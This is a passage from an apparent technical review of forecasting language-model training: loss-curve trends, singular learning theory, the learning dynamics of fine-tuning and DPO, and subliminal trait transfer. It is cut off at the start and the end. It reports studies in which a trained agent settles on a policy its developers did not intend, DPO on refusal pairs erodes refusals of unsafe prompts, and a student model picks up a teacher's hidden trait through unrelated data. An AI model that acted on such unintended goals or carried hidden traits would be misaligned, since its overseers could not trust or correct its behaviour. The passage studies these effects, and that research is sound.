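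The LessWrong contributor gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers an explanation that requires no new law. gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, solved its problems around March 2026, applied two years of accumulated research at once, and then used hardware it had not been able to exploit before. The fast years would then be a return to trend after an unusually slow period. gw presents this as the default hypothesis, not as a certainty.

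If the catch-up explanation is right, a developer without such a setback should show a weaker break. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Techkoll reports that METR finds Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly, partly because it had kept declining in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. This fits the explanation fairly well, although some acceleration at Anthropic remains unexplained. The two companies measured their losses on different data, so their curves are not directly comparable.

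More hardware may not be the main cause. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (2026), in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, quotes Anthropic's Sam McCandlish as saying that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations to train, which is less than people tend to assume. Better methods can change the constants in a scaling law, so *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) extends the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues to separate improvements in the use of data and parameters from increases in their quantity. A forecast that keeps the constants fixed assumes that methods will not improve.

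The measurements may also exaggerate the break. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that the held-out set is small and that OpenAI changed its tokeniser, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokens are longer on average, each is harder to predict, and the loss per token rises even for an equally good model. Improvement before 2026 would then look slower than it was. The test text is code, so a training mix with more code could lower this loss without an equal improvement elsewhere. These problems do not explain the whole break, but they make the ratio of seven an imprecise measure of how much faster pretraining improved.

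The derivation by Cagnetta and colleagues is unaffected in either case, because it concerns the slope for a fixed corpus as the amount of text grows, and OpenAI changed its models, its methods and presumably its data between releases. Testing the derivation here would require a series of runs that differ only in the number of tokens.

Techkoll reports that two broad indices of capability, one from METR and one from the research group Epoch AI, show no break matching the faster fall in loss, so that fall does not mean that finished models improved seven times as fast. METR's tentative explanation is that models also differ in how well they use a long output to work towards an answer, which a loss on single tokens does not measure. Earlier, models improved while the loss barely changed. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that this happened between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years in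 which OpenAI's progress came mostly from later training and reasoning. Kaplan notes that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining but does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows.

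## Predicting when training switches from one solution to another

A forecast of the average loss does not predict sudden changes in a single behaviour, such as the collapse and recovery of OLMo3-32B on the counting puzzle. This is a problem for safety testing. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, points out that tests on earlier checkpoints offer limited assurance about the final model if a capability can appear after a little more training.

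Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe has developed over more than two decades, suggests when training should switch from one solution to another. It describes learning as a competition in which simple solutions have the advantage while data are scarce, and accurate ones gain it as data accumulate. Calculating when the advantage shifts requires a numerical measure of each solution's complexity.

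### Measuring complexity by volume

Classical statistics measures a model's complexity by counting its parameters. This works if every setting of the parameters gives a different function, but in a neural network many settings give the same function. For example, the two-weight network of the previous section multiplies its input by $ab$, so the weights 2 and 3 give the same function as the weights 1 and 6. Statisticians call models with this kind of redundancy singular.

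Watanabe's theory measures volume instead. Take the best parameters in some neighbourhood, allow a small extra loss $\epsilon$, and let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of nearby parameters that stay within that allowance. As $\epsilon$ shrinks, the volume shrinks roughly as a power of it:

$$V(\epsilon) \propto \epsilon^{\lambda}$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient (LLC). *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) describes it as a count of constrained directions, weighted by how the loss rises along them. A direction adds 1/2 if the loss rises as the square of the distance, 1/4 if it rises as the fourth power, and nothing if the direction does not affect the loss. When the allowed increase in loss falls by a factor of 10,000, the distance the parameters can move shrinks 100-fold in the first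 case, 10-fold in the second and not at all in the third.

A model with $d$ parameters, all fixed by the data, has $\lambda = d/2$, and redundancy lowers $\lambda$. For the two-weight network with $ab = 6$, $\lambda$ is 1/2 instead of 1, because moving along the curve of weights whose product is 6 does not change the loss.

A solution with a low local learning coefficient (LLC) tolerates imprecise parameters, so it should also compress well. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, 2025) tested this on the Pythia models with several compression methods. LLC estimates correlated closely with how far the models could be compressed, in some cases linearly. The LLC is thus related to the file size in the compression bounds, but it describes only the parameters near a single checkpoint.

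### The free energy formula

A region's free energy $F$ is the negative logarithm of its unnormalized posterior weight, which is the integral of $e^{-nL(w)}$ times the prior over the region. The region with the lowest free energy has the most posterior weight.

The formula follows from the volume law. With $n$ = 10,000 samples, parameters with 0.001 nats of extra loss have their weight reduced by a factor of $e^{-10}$, or 0.000045. In general, parameters count only if their extra loss is not much larger than $1/n$. They fill a volume proportional to $n^{-\lambda}$, and each has a weight of about $e^{-nL}$, where $L$ is the loss of the best parameters in the region. Multiplying the two and taking the negative logarithm gives Watanabe's approximation:

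$$F \approx nL + \lambda \log n$$

The first term is the total loss on all $n$ samples. The second is a complexity penalty, which grows with $n$ because more data require more precise parameters. The approximation omits smaller terms, including a constant that depends on the prior.

Suppose solution A has a loss of 0.105 and $\lambda = 10$, while solution B has a loss of 0.100 and $\lambda = 40$. B is more accurate but more complex.

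| Samples | Free energy of A | Free energy of B | Lower by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,142 | 1,368 | A, 226 nats |
| 50,000 | 5,358 | 5,433 | A, 75 nats |
| 67,000 | 7,146 | 7,145 | B, 2 nats |
| 100,000 | 10,615 | 10,461 | B, 155 nats |

The two are equal when $0.005n = 30 \log n$, or in general when

$$\frac{n}{\log n} = \frac{\Delta\lambda}{\Delta L}$$

Here the right-hand side is 6,000, which gives a critical sample size of about 67,000. The posterior concentrates on A below that size and on B above it. The change is abrupt because each solution's posterior weight depends exponentially on its free energy. The odds go from 99 to 1 for A to 99 to 1 for B within about 2,000 samples, or 3% of the critical size, although neither solution has changed.

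The predicted switch point is sensitive to small errors. If B's loss were 0.101 instead of 0.100, the switch would happen at about 85,000 samples. If the omitted terms favoured A by 100 nats, the switch would happen about 22,000 samples later than in the original example. Behaviours with little effect on the loss should change late. Correcting the habit that adds 0.00001 nats to the average loss would take about 53 million samples if the correction raised $\lambda$ by 30.

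### Estimating the coefficient from a checkpoint

Nobody can calculate $\lambda$ exactly for a large network. Edmund Lau and colleagues introduced the usual estimator in *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023). It explores the parameters around a checkpoint $w^*$ and measures how much the loss rises on average. In a tightly constrained solution, most small changes do damage, whereas a redundant one leaves plenty of room to move. The procedure is as follows:

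1. Measure the checkpoint's loss on a fixed sample of $n$ examples.
2. Starting from the checkpoint, take many small gradient steps with added random noise and a pull back towards $w^*$:

$$w_{k+1} = w_k - \frac{\eta}{2}\left[n\beta\,\nabla L_n(w_k) + \gamma\,(w_k - w^*)\right] + \sqrt{\eta}\,\xi_k$$

3. Discard the early steps and average the loss over the rest.
4. Subtract the checkpoint's loss and multiply the difference by $n\beta$. The result is the estimate $\hat\lambda$.
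5. Repeat with other random seeds and other settings.

The noisy walk in the second step is called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). The term $\xi_k$ is standard normal noise. The inverse temperature $\beta$ controls how much weight the data get, and a common choice is $1/\log n$. With 10,000 examples, $n\beta$ is 1,086. If the checkpoint's loss is 2.500 and the average loss along the walk is 2.530, the estimate is 33.

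The user also has to choose the strength of the pull $\gamma$, the step size $\eta$, the batch size, the length of the walk and the number of walks. The pull can matter a great deal. Consider a bowl-shaped loss with two directions, one of curvature 1 and the other of curvature 0.01. Its true coefficient is 1. A direction of curvature $\mu$ contributes

$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{n\beta\mu}{n\beta\mu + \gamma}$$

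to the estimate. With $n\beta$ = 1,086, the total is 0.96 for $\gamma = 1$ but only 0.51 for $\gamma = 100$, because the strong pull hides the shallow direction. Estimates from different checkpoints are therefore comparable only if the settings stay the same.

Several signs point to a bad estimate. A negative estimate means the walk reached lower losses than the checkpoint's, so the checkpoint is not at a local minimum. If the loss is still rising at the end, the walk is too short or is leaving the neighbourhood. Walks with different seeds should give similar estimates, and small changes to $\gamma$ or $\eta$ should not change the estimate much. Lau and colleagues also checked how often an exact sampler would accept the proposed steps, and treat a low acceptance rate as a warning. In *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025),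 the sampler needed tuning before it was numerically stable.

Deep linear networks offer a check because their true coefficients are known. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) extended that check to networks with up to 100 million parameters, and the estimates were accurate. But the true coefficients of language models are unknown. In Pythia-1B, which has a billion parameters, Ji and colleagues found that the walk, with standard settings, moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions, so it no longer measured the checkpoint's own solution. When the pull was strong enough to prevent this, the estimate reflected only the pull. They therefore accepted only draws whose predictions diverged from the original model's by at most 0.02 nats.

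### Tests in small models

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, estimated the LLC throughout the training of a language model with 3 million parameters. They divided training into stages at the points where the LLC curve briefly levelled off, then looked for changes in the model that matched the stages.

In the first 900 steps, the model learned which token tends to follow which. By step 6,500 it had also learned common sequences of three and four tokens. This is the order described in the previous section. Between steps 6,500 and 17,000 it formed an induction circuit, in which some attention heads (components that move information between positions) find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that the token that came next will do so again. The fifth and last stage showed no notable change. Runs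 with other random seeds went through similar stages.

This is good evidence that the LLC reflects real changes in the model, some of which are hard to see in the loss, but weaker evidence for the free energy formula. A model changes in many ways during training, so a search for changes in a given interval will often find one, and Hoogland and colleagues did not show that changes in the LLC cause changes in behaviour. A switch like the one from A to B should raise the LLC, but the LLC fell during the first part of the induction circuit's formation. In a second model, which had 50,000 parameters and was trained on regression problems, it fell for most of steps 40,000 to 320,000 while many weights shrank to zero. Becoming simpler at equal loss would also lower the free energy, but Hoogland and colleagues say that no theory yet accounts for these stages.

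Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) compared two known solutions in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*. Each training sequence contained 16 pairs of numbers linked, with some noise, by a linear rule from a fixed set of $M$ rules. The model had to infer the rule from the earlier pairs. It could do this by memorising the set or by using ridge regression, a standard method that works for any linear rule. Memorising gives a lower loss on the training distribution but fails on new rules.

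They trained transformers with 2.65 million parameters on $M$ rules, with $M$ ranging from 1 to 32,768, and also on an unlimited supply of rules. For $M$ between 16 and 128, the models first approached the general method and later switched to memorisation, so their loss on new rules fell and then rose. With 362 rules or more, they kept the general method until the end of training.

The free energy formula accounts for most of this. As $M$ grows, memorisation has a smaller loss advantage and requires a more complex solution, so the switch should come later. In the worked example, halving the difference in loss and doubling the difference in $\lambda$ would delay the switch from 67,000 samples to about 303,000. As expected, the memorising solution had a lower measured LLC than the general one at small $M$ and a higher one at larger $M$. The crossing came roughly where the temporary use of the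 general method began.

Two details do not fit the theory. The LLC of the memorising solution stopped rising once $M$ exceeded 32, which surprised Carroll and colleagues. According to the formula, every model with a finite $M$ should also switch to memorisation eventually, but none of the models above the threshold did. The experiments do not settle whether the models lacked capacity or training time, or whether gradient descent differs from Bayesian learning in a way that matters here.

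In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) extended the theory to reinforcement learning by replacing the loss with regret, the gap between the reward a policy can expect and the highest reward possible. Here $n$ is the number of completed episodes. They derived predictions that regret should fall in sudden steps and that the LLC should rise at each step, and tested them on a simulated mouse looking for cheese on an 11-by-11 grid. In one version, the program put the cheese in the top-left corner with 40% probability and otherwise placed it at random.

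The mouse first moved up or left at random. Later it reliably headed for the top-left corner, picking up the cheese if it could on the way, and finally it went straight to the cheese wherever that was. Over 25 runs, the average LLC estimates for these three policies were 28, 126 and 329, with standard deviations of 6, 47 and 85. Both predictions held, although the estimates also drifted down during the last phase while the policy hardly changed.

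The intermediate policy matters for safety. If training had stopped there, the mouse would have ignored cheese that was not on its way to the corner, even though the developers wanted it to seek cheese. The usual assumption is that such a policy is an unfinished version of the right one. On Elliott and colleagues' account, it can instead be a separate and simpler solution, which the posterior favours as long as

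$$\Delta\lambda > \frac{n}{\log n}\,\Delta G$$

where $\Delta G$ is the difference in regret. More training helps only if it carries $n$ past the critical value. The underlying theorem requires that no episode can earn more than the best expected reward from its starting point, which holds in predictable environments like this grid but often fails where luck plays a part.

### Susceptibilities and larger models

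Garrett Baker and colleagues introduced susceptibilities in *Structural Inference* (2025) to identify which data produced a solution, which a single coefficient cannot show. They measured how the components of a language model with 3 million parameters responded to small shifts in the training data, for example towards program code or legal text. The responses separated the heads that complete common phrases from those in the induction circuit.

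A susceptibility measures how the posterior average of some quantity $\phi$ would change if one training example counted for slightly more. Conveniently, it can be calculated without retraining, from the same kind of random walk that estimates the LLC:

$$\chi = -\mathrm{Cov}\left[\phi,\ \ell - L\right]$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on that example and $L$ is the average training loss. Suppose that in four draws, $\ell - L$ differs from its mean by 0.2, 0.1, −0.1 and −0.2, and that $\phi$, the loss on a set of hard questions, is 1.3, 1.1, 0.9 and 0.7. The covariance is 0.035, so $\chi$ is −0.035. Parameters that do well on the example also tend to do well on the hard questions, so giving the example more weight should lower the loss on those questions.

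Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, used this to correct a reward model, which scores answers so that other models can learn from them. The model had 9 billion parameters and favoured long, heavily formatted answers. They calculated susceptibilities for the training examples, reweighted the examples in a way that should reduce the bias, and retrained the model. Accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% when the worse answer had the more elaborate style, and fell from 87.6% to 73.6% when the better answer did. Overall accuracy stayed about the same. The same example weights also reduced the bias in a model with 27 billion parameters.

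This is a stronger test than matching stages to an LLC curve, because Wang, Donoway and Murfet calculated the intervention first and then retrained to see whether it worked. But they predicted a change in degree rather than a sudden switch, and they did not predict when it would happen. The intervention also made accuracy collapse on questions that sound sensitive but that a model should answer. They traced this collapse to a small class of training examples only afterwards.

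The reward model is among the largest models on which researchers have made such measurements. Ji and colleagues list work on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on a reward model with 9 billion. Timaeus, the research organisation behind most of the studies above, says it has verified key predictions of singular learning theory and scaled its techniques to billions of parameters. These are separate achievements, because the tests of competition between solutions used far smaller models.

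The link between geometry and function is weaker in Pythia-1B than in smaller models. Ji and colleagues identified a circuit for matching brackets by switching components off, then measured the geometry around all 144 components (attention heads and other blocks) at 154 checkpoints. Changes in curvature between neighbouring checkpoints had a median rank correlation of 0.51 with changes in the damage from switching a component off, but much of this correlation came from a trend common to the whole model. At the final checkpoint, sampled LLC estimates ranked the components by importance with a correlation of 0.64, but the correlation was only 0.16 on brackets in natural text.

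Ji and colleagues also asked whether the LLC adds anything beyond ordinary curvature, which is easier to measure. In the region where the predictions stay nearly the same, the LLC added almost nothing. At one representative setting, the terms beyond curvature typically changed the estimate by 0.03%.

### Does gradient descent act like Bayesian inference?

The free energy formula describes a Bayesian posterior, but developers train models with gradient steps. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) lists special conditions under which the two are equivalent: small random batches, very small steps, and gradient noise that changes slowly as the parameters change. Training then resembles the noisy walk of the LLC estimator, and after enough time it visits parameters in proportion to their probability under a posterior that may weight the data more or less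 than usual.

Real training violates these conditions and stops long before exploring the whole space. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) calls the claim that training draws samples from the posterior "likely false" for real networks. Even a sampler designed to draw from the posterior would take unrealistically long, and ordinary gradient steps also deviate from the posterior on small scales.

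Gradient descent can get stuck at a worse solution because it has to find a path to a better one, whereas a Bayesian posterior moves to the better solution however high the barrier in between. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) derives a Bayesian theory of how attention heads learn to copy. Its predictions agree with training by Adam, a widely used optimiser, but only after runs that got stuck at worse solutions are removed. A developer with only one expensive run cannot exclude it in this way, so the predictions may not hold for that run.

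The deep linear network of the previous section shows how to distinguish the two accounts. In that network, a pattern of strength 1 that starts at 0.001 is half learned at time 3.45. If it starts at 0.000001, it is half learned at time 6.91, because the weights grow very slowly at first. The starting point enters the free energy formula only through the prior. If smaller starting weights delay a sudden improvement while everything else stays the same, the delay comes from the dynamics of gradient descent, not from the balance between loss and complexity.

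Defenders of the Bayesian approach usually make a weaker claim. Elliott and colleagues take the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis from earlier work on small autoencoders. Under this hypothesis, every sudden transition in training corresponds to one in the posterior, but not necessarily at the same time. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) treats gradient descent as a modified Bayesian sampler, restricted by which regions it can reach. Despite their warning about gradient steps, Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that the theory has been a useful guide in experiments.

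The experiments support this weaker claim. Predictions of the order of the solutions and the direction of change in the LLC were often right in small models, but they don't give the training step at which the switch happens. Predicting that step requires converting $n$ into training steps. Elliott and colleagues take $n$ to be the batch size multiplied by the number of steps, but they say that the exact relation between the posterior and gradient descent remains an open problem.

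### Does the formula hold at realistic sizes?

Even for a perfect Bayesian learner, the approximation is exact only as $n$ grows without limit while the network stays the same size. Dmitry Vaintrob argues in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* that large networks may never come close to this regime, because the amount of data needed to guarantee the approximation can grow exponentially with the number of parameters. The theory also relies on directions in parameter space that leave the loss exactly unchanged. In a real network, many directions change the loss slightly, and with enough data each of these small effects eventually matters.

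Vaintrob gives the example of splitting a large weight matrix into two smaller ones. The patterns in such matrices weaken gradually, with no gap between those that matter and those that do not. A singular approximation must treat the weak patterns as zero, which gives the wrong free energy and even the wrong rate of growth.

The later measurements on Pythia-1B fit this objection. Ji and colleagues found that the part of the estimate due to curvature kept growing with the inverse temperature, roughly as its 0.6 power over a 100-fold range. If the theory's limit applied, the estimate should settle at $\lambda$. This growth makes the estimate about 16 times larger at the top of the range than at the bottom. If both coefficients in the worked example were 16 times larger, the predicted switch would move from 67,000 samples to about 1.4 million. An LLC estimate can still be useful for comparing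 checkpoints at fixed settings, but using it in the formula to predict when the switch will happen is not justified without evidence that the estimate has settled.

Vaintrob thinks the quantities measured in the experiments are informative about learning whether or not singularities explain them, and he praises the work on susceptibilities in particular.

Joar Skalse's objection in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* is different. He argues that the theory does not explain why neural networks generalise. A low $\lambda$ means that a given network can easily represent a function, but that does not necessarily make the function a natural guess. Skalse constructed a model of polynomials in which ease of representation does not match how natural a guess the function is. In the comments, one defender of the theory agreed that it does not yet explain generalisation and saw its present value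 in "understanding phase transitions and emergent structure". Another called the polynomial example pathological, and Skalse agreed. Even so, the example shows that forecasters cannot assume that honest behaviour, or any other behaviour that is simple to describe, has the lower $\lambda$.

### From explanation to forecast

Most of these results explain transitions that researchers already knew about. One reason is that the formula requires the loss and coefficient of both solutions. Before the switch, researchers can measure the current solution but not the next one, because the model hasn't found it yet. Carroll and colleagues could compare the two because they had trained other models that ended up at each one. For a frontier model, a developer would have to find the second solution in smaller models, or by training on altered data, and then show that its loss and coefficient carry over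 to the frontier model.

Early signs inside the model may be easier to use. In the language model that Hoogland and colleagues studied, the heads of the later induction circuit began to work together before the model's outputs or attention patterns measurably changed. A developer who already knew the mechanism could have expected the change, but developers seldom know the mechanism behind a behaviour that nobody has yet seen.

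*Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) uses batch size and context length to predict when induction heads form, and finds that the timing does not depend on model size. The rule comes from measured training runs and does not use free energy. Researchers can fit such a rule to some runs and test it on others because the transition recurs across runs.

Researchers do not seem to have published any case in which they predicted a transition in safety-relevant behaviour, including its timing, and then observed it. The closest example in a toy setting is the mouse's preference for the corner, but similar experiments had already shown that preference, and the theory predicted only the direction of change. The reward model prediction succeeded at a useful scale, but it was not a prediction of a switch.

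Fine-tuning offers a candidate for such a test. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which models learned a general tendency towards harmful answers within a narrow window of training steps. It proposes that the change in behaviour follows a peak in the size of the gradient, after a delay that grows with the logarithm of the model's capability. The delay should also depend on the rank of the small set of added weights that the fine-tuning trains. If either relation is absent in experiments, the proposal is wrong. A group with several open models could run these experiments, provided it decided how to measure capability and how to define the change in behaviour before looking at the results.

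## Predicting the side effects of fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can change a model's responses to prompts that are not in its training examples. A model trained to refuse requests for bomb recipes may also refuse questions about fireworks, because the same parameters are used to answer both. In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) analyse such side effects with a formula that estimates how much a single gradient step on one prompt changes the probability of any answer to another prompt.

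### One training step

Suppose that every answer is a single token. Let $x_u$ be the prompt in the training example and $x_o$ the prompt we observe. For each prompt, $z$ stands for the model's scores and $\pi$ for its probabilities. The effect of the update passes through four stages:

1. The loss has a gradient with respect to the scores for $x_u$. For the usual loss it is $G = \pi(x_u) - e_y$, where $e_y$ is 1 for the target answer and 0 for all others.
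2. Gradient descent turns this into a change in the parameters, $\Delta\theta = -\eta\, J(x_u)^\top G$. The matrix $J(x)$ holds the derivatives of the scores for prompt $x$ with respect to the parameters.
3. The new parameters change the scores for the observed prompt by about $J(x_o)\,\Delta\theta = -\eta\, K G$, where $K = J(x_o)\,J(x_u)^\top$.
4. The softmax turns these changes into changes in log-probability. Each answer's log-probability changes by its own score change minus the probability-weighted average of all the score changes. In matrix form, this is multiplication by $A = I - \mathbf{1}\,\pi(x_o)^\top$.

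Together, the four stages give

$$\Delta \log \pi(x_o) \approx -\eta\, A(x_o)\, K(x_o, x_u)\, G(x_u)$$

$G$ is the training signal, and $A$ depends only on the model's current probabilities for the observed prompt. $K$, the empirical neural tangent kernel, measures how similar the two prompts are from the network's perspective. It is large when the same parameter changes affect the scores for both prompts, so it may not match how similar they seem to a person.

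In the fireworks case, suppose the model can refuse, help or ask for details. On the bomb prompt, it gives these answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the training example is a refusal, so $G$ is (−0.5, 0.3, 0.2). Let $K$ be 0.4 times the identity matrix and $\eta$ be 0.1. The scores on the fireworks prompt then change by 0.020, −0.012 and −0.008. If the probabilities there start at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the weighted average of these changes is −0.0044, so the log-probability of refusing rises by 0.0244 and the probability rises from 0.200 to 0.205. If $K$ were zero, the probability of refusing would not change, and if $K$ were negative, it would fall.

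*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies the formula to this problem, the refusal of harmless prompts that look harmful, but tracks only the first token of the answer. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) treats each token of a longer answer as a separate prediction given the tokens before it. The change in the prediction for one observed token is then the sum of contributions from all the tokens in the training answer.

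### From one step to many

The formula leaves out terms of order $\eta^2$, so it is accurate only for small steps. Over $N$ steps the errors add up to something like $N\eta^2$. If we recalculate all three factors after every step, halving the step size and doubling the number of steps halves the total error. This lets us explain a run after it has finished. To forecast a run from the starting checkpoint, we also need to know how the kernel will change, and the simplest assumption is that it hardly changes at all.

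*Can DPO Learn Diverse Human Values?* (Im and Li, 2024) studies a case in which this assumption is exactly true. Im and Li train only the final layer, which converts the network's internal vector for a prompt into scores, so the similarity of two prompts stays fixed. Their examples are preferences for one token over another. Training on one preference affects another in proportion to the inner product of the two prompts' vectors, multiplied by a number that measures how far the preferences agree. This number is 2 if they are identical, −2 if they are reversed and 0 if they have no token in common. From this, Im and Li derive guarantees that hold after a limited number of steps. For a model that has to learn ten separate values, such as risk aversion, the theory requires more than 875 examples of each.

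Ordinary fine-tuning also changes the deeper layers, and the kernel changes with them. Adam rescales each parameter's gradient, so the plain kernel is only approximate even for a single step. The formula is therefore mostly used to predict direction and order.

Ren tested several of these predictions on Pythia models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters and on two Qwen models. He fine-tuned the models on 5,000 prompts with good answers and tracked the probabilities of 14 types of response to 500 of the prompts. Rephrasings of the good answer should become more likely at first, because their kernel with it is large. They should later become less likely, because $G$ shrinks as the model learns the good answer, and the good answer's growing probability must come from other responses. Scrambled sentences have a small kernel with the good answer, so they should become less likely from the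 start. In the experiments, both types of response changed as predicted.

An answer taken from a different training question became steadily more likely throughout fine-tuning, although it made no sense as a response to the question being asked. Its probability rose both because it resembled the correct answer and because the model was also trained on it with its original question. Ren hypothesizes that this explains one kind of hallucination, in which a model answers one question with facts or phrases that belong to another.

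### The squeezing effect

Some training methods also push answers down, which can have a surprising effect on answers that they do not target. Suppose that three tokens have probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, that the scores themselves are the parameters, and that training lowers the log-probability of the third token with a step of size 1. The scores change by +0.7, +0.2 and −0.9. The new probabilities are

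$$\frac{0.7e^{0.7}}{1.695} = 0.83, \qquad \frac{0.2e^{0.2}}{1.695} = 0.14, \qquad \frac{0.1e^{-0.9}}{1.695} = 0.02$$

The second token has lost more than a quarter of its probability, although the step did not target it. After three such steps, its probability is 0.04 and the first token's is 0.96. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect.

It arises because each untargeted score rises in proportion to the token's own probability, so the leader gains most. If training pushes down token $k$, the one-step formula gives, for every other token $j$,

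$$\Delta \log p_j \approx \eta\left(p_j + p_k - \sum_i p_i^2\right)$$

In the example, the sum of squares is 0.54, so every token with a probability below 0.44 becomes less likely. For a step of size 1, the formula gives the correct sign of each change but not its magnitude. It predicts a change of −0.24 for the second token, and the true change is −0.33. The formula also shows that squeezing should not occur if training pushes down the leading token instead, because both others would gain. The risk arises when training pushes down an already unlikely token while the model strongly favours another.

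### Preferred answers that become less likely

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a common method that pushes answers down. It trains on pairs of a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$ to the same prompt, with the loss

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-)}\right]\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before DPO, and $\beta$ is a constant such as 0.1. The loss depends only on the gap between the log-probabilities of the two answers. If the log-probability of the preferred answer falls by 5 nats and that of the rejected answer by 25, the gap widens by 20 and the loss drops from 0.69 to 0.13. Training appears to have gone well, even though the preferred answer is about 150 times less likely than before.

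*DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that this happens in practice, with both answers losing likelihood on test data as well as on the training set. Ren and Sutherland attribute the decline in long runs to squeezing, because DPO keeps pushing down rejected answers that the model was already very unlikely to write. The loss pushes less once the gap between the two answers is wide, but according to *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that also process images, the push often remains too strong when the rejected answer is easy to reject. Ren and Sutherland's remedy is to include the rejected answers in the supervised fine-tuning that comes before DPO. This makes those answers more likely, so pushing them down later squeezes the other answers less. Drawing the rejected answers from the current model should help for the same reason.

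However, squeezing cannot be the whole explanation. When both answers are single tokens, the two pushes act on the same list of scores, and the parts proportional to the probabilities cancel. If training adjusted the scores directly, the preferred token would always gain probability. But in *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) found that the preferred token could lose most of its probability when they trained three models with DPO, each time on one prompt and one pair of tokens. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, averaged over ten prompts. Most of the lost probability went to harmless variants such as "yes". But when OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and the opposite answer, "Yes", gained probability.

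The explanation lies in the kernel, which is not an identity matrix in a real network. A model computes a token's score as the inner product of its internal vector for the context with a vector for that token. When training moves the context vector, it therefore moves the scores of related tokens together. DPO moves the context vector in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's. Take made-up vectors in which the first number stands for agreement and the second for emphasis:

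| Token | Vector | Inner product with "No" minus "Never", (0.2, −0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| No | (−1, 0) | −0.20 |
| Never | (−1.2, 0.5) | −0.49 |
| Yes | (1, 0) | +0.20 |

Training widens the gap between "No" and "Never", as the loss is designed to do, but "Yes" gains the most probability. The parts of the model's representations that the two negative words share cancel out, and the remaining difference happens to point towards "Yes". Razin and colleagues prove a general version of this result. The more similarly the model represents the two answers, the more probability the preferred one tends to lose.

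For longer answers they derive a similarity score that can be computed before training. Add up the internal vectors for all positions in the preferred answer to get $h^+$, and do the same for the rejected answer to get $h^-$. The centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, is

$$h^+\!\cdot h^- - \|h^+\|^2$$

If $h^+$ is (3, 1), a rejected answer with $h^-$ = (4, 1) scores 13 − 10 = 3, and one with (1, 3) scores 6 − 10 = −4. DPO should lower the preferred answer's probability more when trained on the pair with the higher score. Razin and colleagues tested this by ranking the examples in standard preference datasets by score and training on groups of 512 from five points in the ranking. The order of the groups by score exactly matched their order by how much probability the preferred answers lost, and in the groups with the lowest scores the preferred answers became more likely. The number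 of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict these changes.

In the most worrying test, Razin and colleagues had two models answer each unsafe prompt twice, labelled refusals as preferable, and trained each model with DPO on its own answers. The refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. For over 70% of the prompts, both answers had been refusals, so training had lowered the probability of one refusal in favour of a very similar one. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the drop.

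This is one of the better predictions in the field. The score comes from a derivation, anyone can calculate it from a checkpoint before training, and it outperformed the obvious alternatives. However, the derivation treats the internal vectors as free parameters, which they are not. For long answers, it also rarely shows where the lost probability will go, which determines whether the loss is harmless.

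### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Developers often train one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). In 2025 Cloud and colleagues discovered that this can transmit traits that the outputs do not seem to contain, and called the effect subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises their main experiment, in which a teacher told to love cats, for example, continues sequences of numbers. A student trained only on these numbers may then name the cat as its favourite animal. The effect was reliable in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also appeared in the open model Qwen2.5-7B.

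Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that makes this less mysterious. Teacher and student start from the same parameters $\theta_0$. The teacher takes one small step $d = -\epsilon \nabla L_T(\theta_0)$ to reduce its loss $L_T$, for example a loss that rewards a love of cats. The student then takes a small step to imitate the teacher's outputs on any data at all. Let $J$ be the derivatives of the outputs on these data with respect to the parameters. The teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about $Jd$, so with a squared-error loss the student moves by $\eta J^\top J d$. The inner product of the two movements is

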